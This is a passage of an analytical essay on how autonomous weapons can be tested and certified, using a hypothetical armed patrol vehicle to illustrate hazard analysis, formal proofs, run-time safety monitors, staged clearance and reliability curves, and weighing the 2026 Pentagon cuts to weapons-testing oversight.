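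Next, the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. For the operator's "stop" command, there are four possibilities:

- the operator does not send it when a lorry drives into the line of fire;
- the operator sends it when stopping is dangerous, for instance while the vehicle is crossing a road in front of a convoy;
- the operator sends it too late, after the gun has fired;
- the operator holds it for too short a time, so the vehicle resumes its attack while the lorry is still there.

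In the fourth step, they work out why each of these might happen. The operator might fail to send the command because the video has frozen and still shows an empty road. Or two operators may be changing shifts, each believing the other is watching. Each scenario can lead to a design change, a rule for the crew or a new test.

The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For example, the instructions for handing control between the person and the software were sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have been safe.

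That is an impressive result for an analysis on paper. But it is only one case, and it does not show how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident, or whether another team using another method would also have found them. The method yields no probabilities, and the department warns that the quality of the analysis varies widely with who does it. The method also assumes that the diagram is right. If the analysts leave out the mechanic, they will not consider what happens when the mechanic leaves the gun in test mode.

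### What a mathematical proof covers

For a few properties, engineers can do better than testing. In model checking, they build a finite model of the system, and a program checks whether any reachable state breaks a given rule. The patrol vehicle's rule might be that the gun can fire only if the calculated position is inside the strip, the gun points away from the depot and the operator has not sent "stop".

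If 20 yes-or-no variables describe the software that enforces this rule, it has at most 1,048,576 states, and a computer can check them all in moments. The proof covers every state in the model, whereas the 40 live runs at the boundary would rule out only failure rates above 7.2%. With 60 variables, the software could have more than a billion billion states, and checking a billion per second would take over 36 years. Better methods avoid checking each state individually, but the department notes that formal verification can still become too expensive for very large systems. Engineers can instead write a proof using interactive software, but this takes time and requires specialists.

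A proof is reliable only if the model matches the real software and hardware, the engineers chose the right rule, and the inputs are accurate. The last condition is the weakest for this vehicle. If an enemy spoofs satellite navigation and shifts the calculated position by 300 metres, the gun can fire outside the strip without breaking the rule, because the rule refers only to the calculated position.

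Engineers cannot prove in this way that the vehicle will never attack a bus, because nobody can define a bus exactly in terms of pixels. At best, they might prove something narrower about the recognition software, such as that no slight change in brightness would alter how it classifies one particular picture.

### Run-time assurance and the shared sensor

Engineers can also accept that the complicated software will sometimes be wrong and limit what it can do. In run-time assurance, a simpler program that they have verified separately monitors the autonomous software and takes over near a safety limit. For the patrol vehicle, it would work like this:

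1. The autonomous software proposes an action, such as driving towards the fence at 10 metres a second.
2. The monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed and calculates where the action would lead.
3. It compares the result with fixed limits on position, speed and the direction of the gun.
4. If the action stays within the limits, the monitor lets it through.
5. If not, the monitor blocks it, brakes and locks the gun.
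6. It records the event, and the vehicle stays still until an operator releases it.

The monitor has to act early enough to stop the vehicle before it reaches the limit. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle whose brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second needs 12.5 metres to stop. It travels another 2 metres during the monitor's reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and its estimated position may be off by 3 metres, so the monitor has to step in at least 17.5 metres before the limit. On loose gravel, where braking is half as strong, the distance is 30 metres. If the designers assume gravel everywhere, the vehicle will often stop unnecessarily, and soldiers may look for a way to switch the monitor off. The department considers it a significant challenge to define such boundaries when many quantities matter at once. The monitor also needs testing.

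The monitor is useful because it can be small and predictable even if the software it supervises is neither. When engineers retrain the recognition software, the monitor still enforces the same limits. Like the safety pilots in the X-62A, it also lets testers try riskier manoeuvres.

This protection is much weaker if the monitor relies on the same faulty sensor as the autonomous software. Suppose that, without a monitor, the vehicle would fire outside the strip on one patrol in 1,000, half the time because of a software error and half because its satellite navigation gave the wrong position. A monitor that catches 99% of the software errors but uses the same navigation receiver will approve every shot based on a wrong position. The rate therefore falls only to about one patrol in 2,000, whereas it would fall to one in 100,000 if software caused all the errors.

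A second receiver would not help much, because the same false signal could cause the same error in both. A better check would be to count the turns of the wheels and measure the vehicle's movements with an inertial sensor, neither of which needs an outside signal. If this exposed 90% of the position errors, the rate would be about one patrol in 18,000. The vehicle would also stop more often, whenever the two positions differed by too much.

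Stopping must also be safe. A patrol vehicle can usually stand still with its gun locked, though perhaps not during an ambush. A missile in flight has no equally simple way to stop. A monitor that uses only position and speed data cannot determine whether the gun is aimed at a tank or a tractor, so the first sub-claim still depends on the recognition tests.

### Clearing narrow tasks first

Under task-based certification, officials first clear a system for specific tasks in limited operations, then allow more as evidence accumulates. The patrol vehicle might progress through four stages.

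| Cleared task | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|
| Drive the route by day with the gun unloaded | Few unnecessary stops and no collisions |
| Carry a loaded gun, with an operator approving each shot | 3,000 varied encounters in which the software alone would have made no wrong attack |
| Fire without approval by day | Separate tests at night, with the night camera |
| Fire without approval by day and night | Continued monitoring |

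During the second stage, the vehicle records what the software would have done before the operator answers. If the 3,000 encounters are independent, a record with no errors rules out an error rate above one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and nobody is put at risk by an unapproved shot. The record covers only the objects that turned up at the depot, which may include many jackals and few enemy vehicles.

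A test designed for people is too short for software, even if the task is the same. An examiner who watches someone drive for 40 minutes can assume a great deal about that person, for instance that they can tell a child from a plastic bag. Software may handle every junction perfectly and still fail at something no examiner would think to check.

Human performance can still provide a benchmark. If soldiers on guard misidentify 2% of vehicles, officials might ask the software to do better. To reliably distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% rate, testers would need about 2,300 encounters each for the soldiers and the software, under the same conditions. The Department of Defense points out that suitable human standards may not exist. Average error rates can also mislead, because a software fault is present in every vehicle that runs the software, while other soldiers usually don't share one soldier's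 mistakes.

Gradual clearance works only if units stay within the limits. If officials have cleared a vehicle only for daylight, a commander who is short of guards will be tempted to use it at night. Engineers can build some limits into the software, and the monitor can enforce them.

### Growth curves

Testers can judge when a system might be ready for its next task by plotting its failures over time and fitting a curve. A common choice is N(t) = λt^β, where N is the total number of failures after t hours of testing, and λ and β are constants estimated from the results. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer.

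Suppose the vehicle has had 20 failures after 100 hours and 80 after 1,000. Then β is about 0.6, and the current failure rate on the curve is about one every 21 hours, compared with about one every 8 hours at the 100-hour mark. If the trend continues, the vehicle will reach one failure every 40 hours after about 5,200 hours of testing, and one every 100 hours only after about 52,000.

The growth curve assumes that engineers keep finding and repairing faults in the same way, and most growth models don't account for changes in the environment. The failure rate may jump when testers move from daylight to night, even though the vehicle has improved, and it may fall without any real improvement if they repeat easy patrols. Growth curves work best for frequent problems such as unnecessary stops. Wrong attacks matter most, but they should be so rare that there are hardly any points to fit a curve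 to, and counting them together with frequent failures would hide them.

### How much testing is enough?

None of these methods determines how much doubt officials should accept. The Pentagon's current leaders think earlier officials worried too much about fielding a bad weapon and too little about fielding a good one late. Vincent reports that in the corrected counter-drone memo, dated 5 November 2026, Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth also writes that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

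A test report lists the ways a weapon might fail but doesn't cover the soldiers who might die waiting for it, and officials should know about both.

The second argument for speed concerns cost and quantity. IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul* (May 2026) reports that Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, told Congress that American forces were winning every engagement but "losing on the cost exchange". He wants more cheap, mass-produced weapons alongside the expensive ones. Buyers of cheap weapons can also learn by using them. Steckler reports that Ukraine has cut its testing and approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

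Steckler thinks this works for cheap, semi-autonomous systems with human operators, but that next-generation fighters probably warrant years of evaluation. His distinction depends partly on price, which is the wrong measure of the danger to other people. A $500 drone that misses costs its owner $500, but if it flies into a bus, the harm is unrelated to its price. Soldiers also can't stop using a faulty weapon until they notice the fault, which is harder if nobody was watching when it chose its target.

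People who want more testing argue that rushing can cause delays as well as deaths. Steckler gives two American examples. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade attack drones fairly quickly, but their limited initial testing left them unprepared for jamming in Ukraine, and they performed below expectations. The missile defence system THAAD, under contract since 1992, repeatedly failed tests in its early years. Its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control, and the first system entered service only in 2008. CNAS also notes that errors are cheapest to correct early in development.

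These cases are evidence, but an analyst selected them, and other cases support the opposite conclusion. In 2011 the Navy received an urgent request for what became the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. It first flew about a year after the 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet the following year, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up. The case could be used to argue for faster fielding, since six years of further development and assessment delayed the aircraft without preventing the accidents. But there might have been more accidents without that work. Settling the matter would require comparing many similar programmes that had different amounts of testing, and none of these analyses does so.

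Testing can also affect whether soldiers trust a system enough to use it. Steckler argues that dismantling the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage them from adopting AI at all. The Patriot accidents support him to some extent, since the Air Force responded by forbidding the batteries to fire without its permission.

The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced the office that could supply some of the missing evidence. Hegseth justified the cuts of May 2025 by saying that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not support speed or efficiency. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* gives the department's estimate of the saving as more than $300 million a year. The office had 94 staff, so that is over $3 million a person, and most of the saving presumably has to come from something other than salaries. (The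 94 included 82 civilians, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts, so the two must be counting differently.)

In a report of 30 June, GAO (2026) confirms that the cuts have constrained the office's oversight. The end of work under one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff also worried that the services could use a faster acquisition pathway to avoid some tests. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active programmes on that pathway in February 2026. GAO's auditors warn that weapons may reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". This evidence of weaker oversight does not yet show that the weapons are worse, because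 the services may have tested the other programmes well.

The Pentagon is scrapping its public reports on weapons testing, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), so it may become harder to find out how evidence is combined in a decision to field a system. The Pentagon says the cuts to its testing office save money, while critics expect costly mistakes.

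MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter of 19 October in which West and a colleague promise that evidence from competitions, exercises and combat performance will still decide which autonomous systems the department buys in quantity. Like the competition at Fort Benning, these sources are better at showing whether a drone hits its target than how often it would attack a tractor by mistake.

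An invented example can separate the factual part of the dispute from the moral part. Suppose ambushes kill two soldiers a month on foot patrols around the depot, and the patrol vehicle would replace those patrols. In its present state, the vehicle would kill one person by mistake every two months. Three more months of testing and repair would reduce that to one every ten months.

| Deaths over the whole period | Field it now | Test for three more months |
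|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 6.9 |
| 24 months | 12 | 8.1 |

Fielding the vehicle now saves lives if the Army needs it for less than about 14 months. After that, it causes more deaths than it prevents. Soldiers also make mistakes, and if the foot patrols killed a bystander every four months, the break-even point would move to about 16 months. These rates are all measurable in principle, so officials who disagree about them can look for better data.

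But the table adds together the deaths of different kinds of people. Most of those who die because of waiting are soldiers, who know they are in a war and have some means of defending themselves, while those the vehicle kills may be herders. Testing cannot settle whether these deaths should count equally, or whether a mistake by a machine is worse than the same mistake by a frightened sentry, because both are value judgments. The law of war also limits this trade-off, since an army may not use an indiscriminate weapon merely because it saves more of the army's own soldiers than it kills civilians.

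There are usually options between fielding a weapon now and waiting. The Army could send the vehicle out at once with an operator approving each shot, and continue testing in the meantime. That might save most of the soldiers and most of the herders, provided that the radio link works and the operator has time to look. CNAS suggests saving time by adapting the safety rules for trials, because a crash of an uncrewed vehicle puts fewer people at risk. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators in May 2026 that policy has to account for the different risk levels of autonomous systems. For example, fielding a machine that clears mines in an empty field does not require the same evidence as fielding one that fires near a village.

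The Department of Defense advises programmes to document, before deployment, how much risk they will tolerate and what range of behaviour is acceptable. For the patrol vehicle, an official might have to sign a statement that one wrong attack in 2,000 daytime patrols is acceptable at this depot until the end of March. Hegseth's memo already requires a record of the risk of waiting for counter-drone weapons. If officials kept both records for every autonomous weapon, an investigator could later compare what they expected with what happened.
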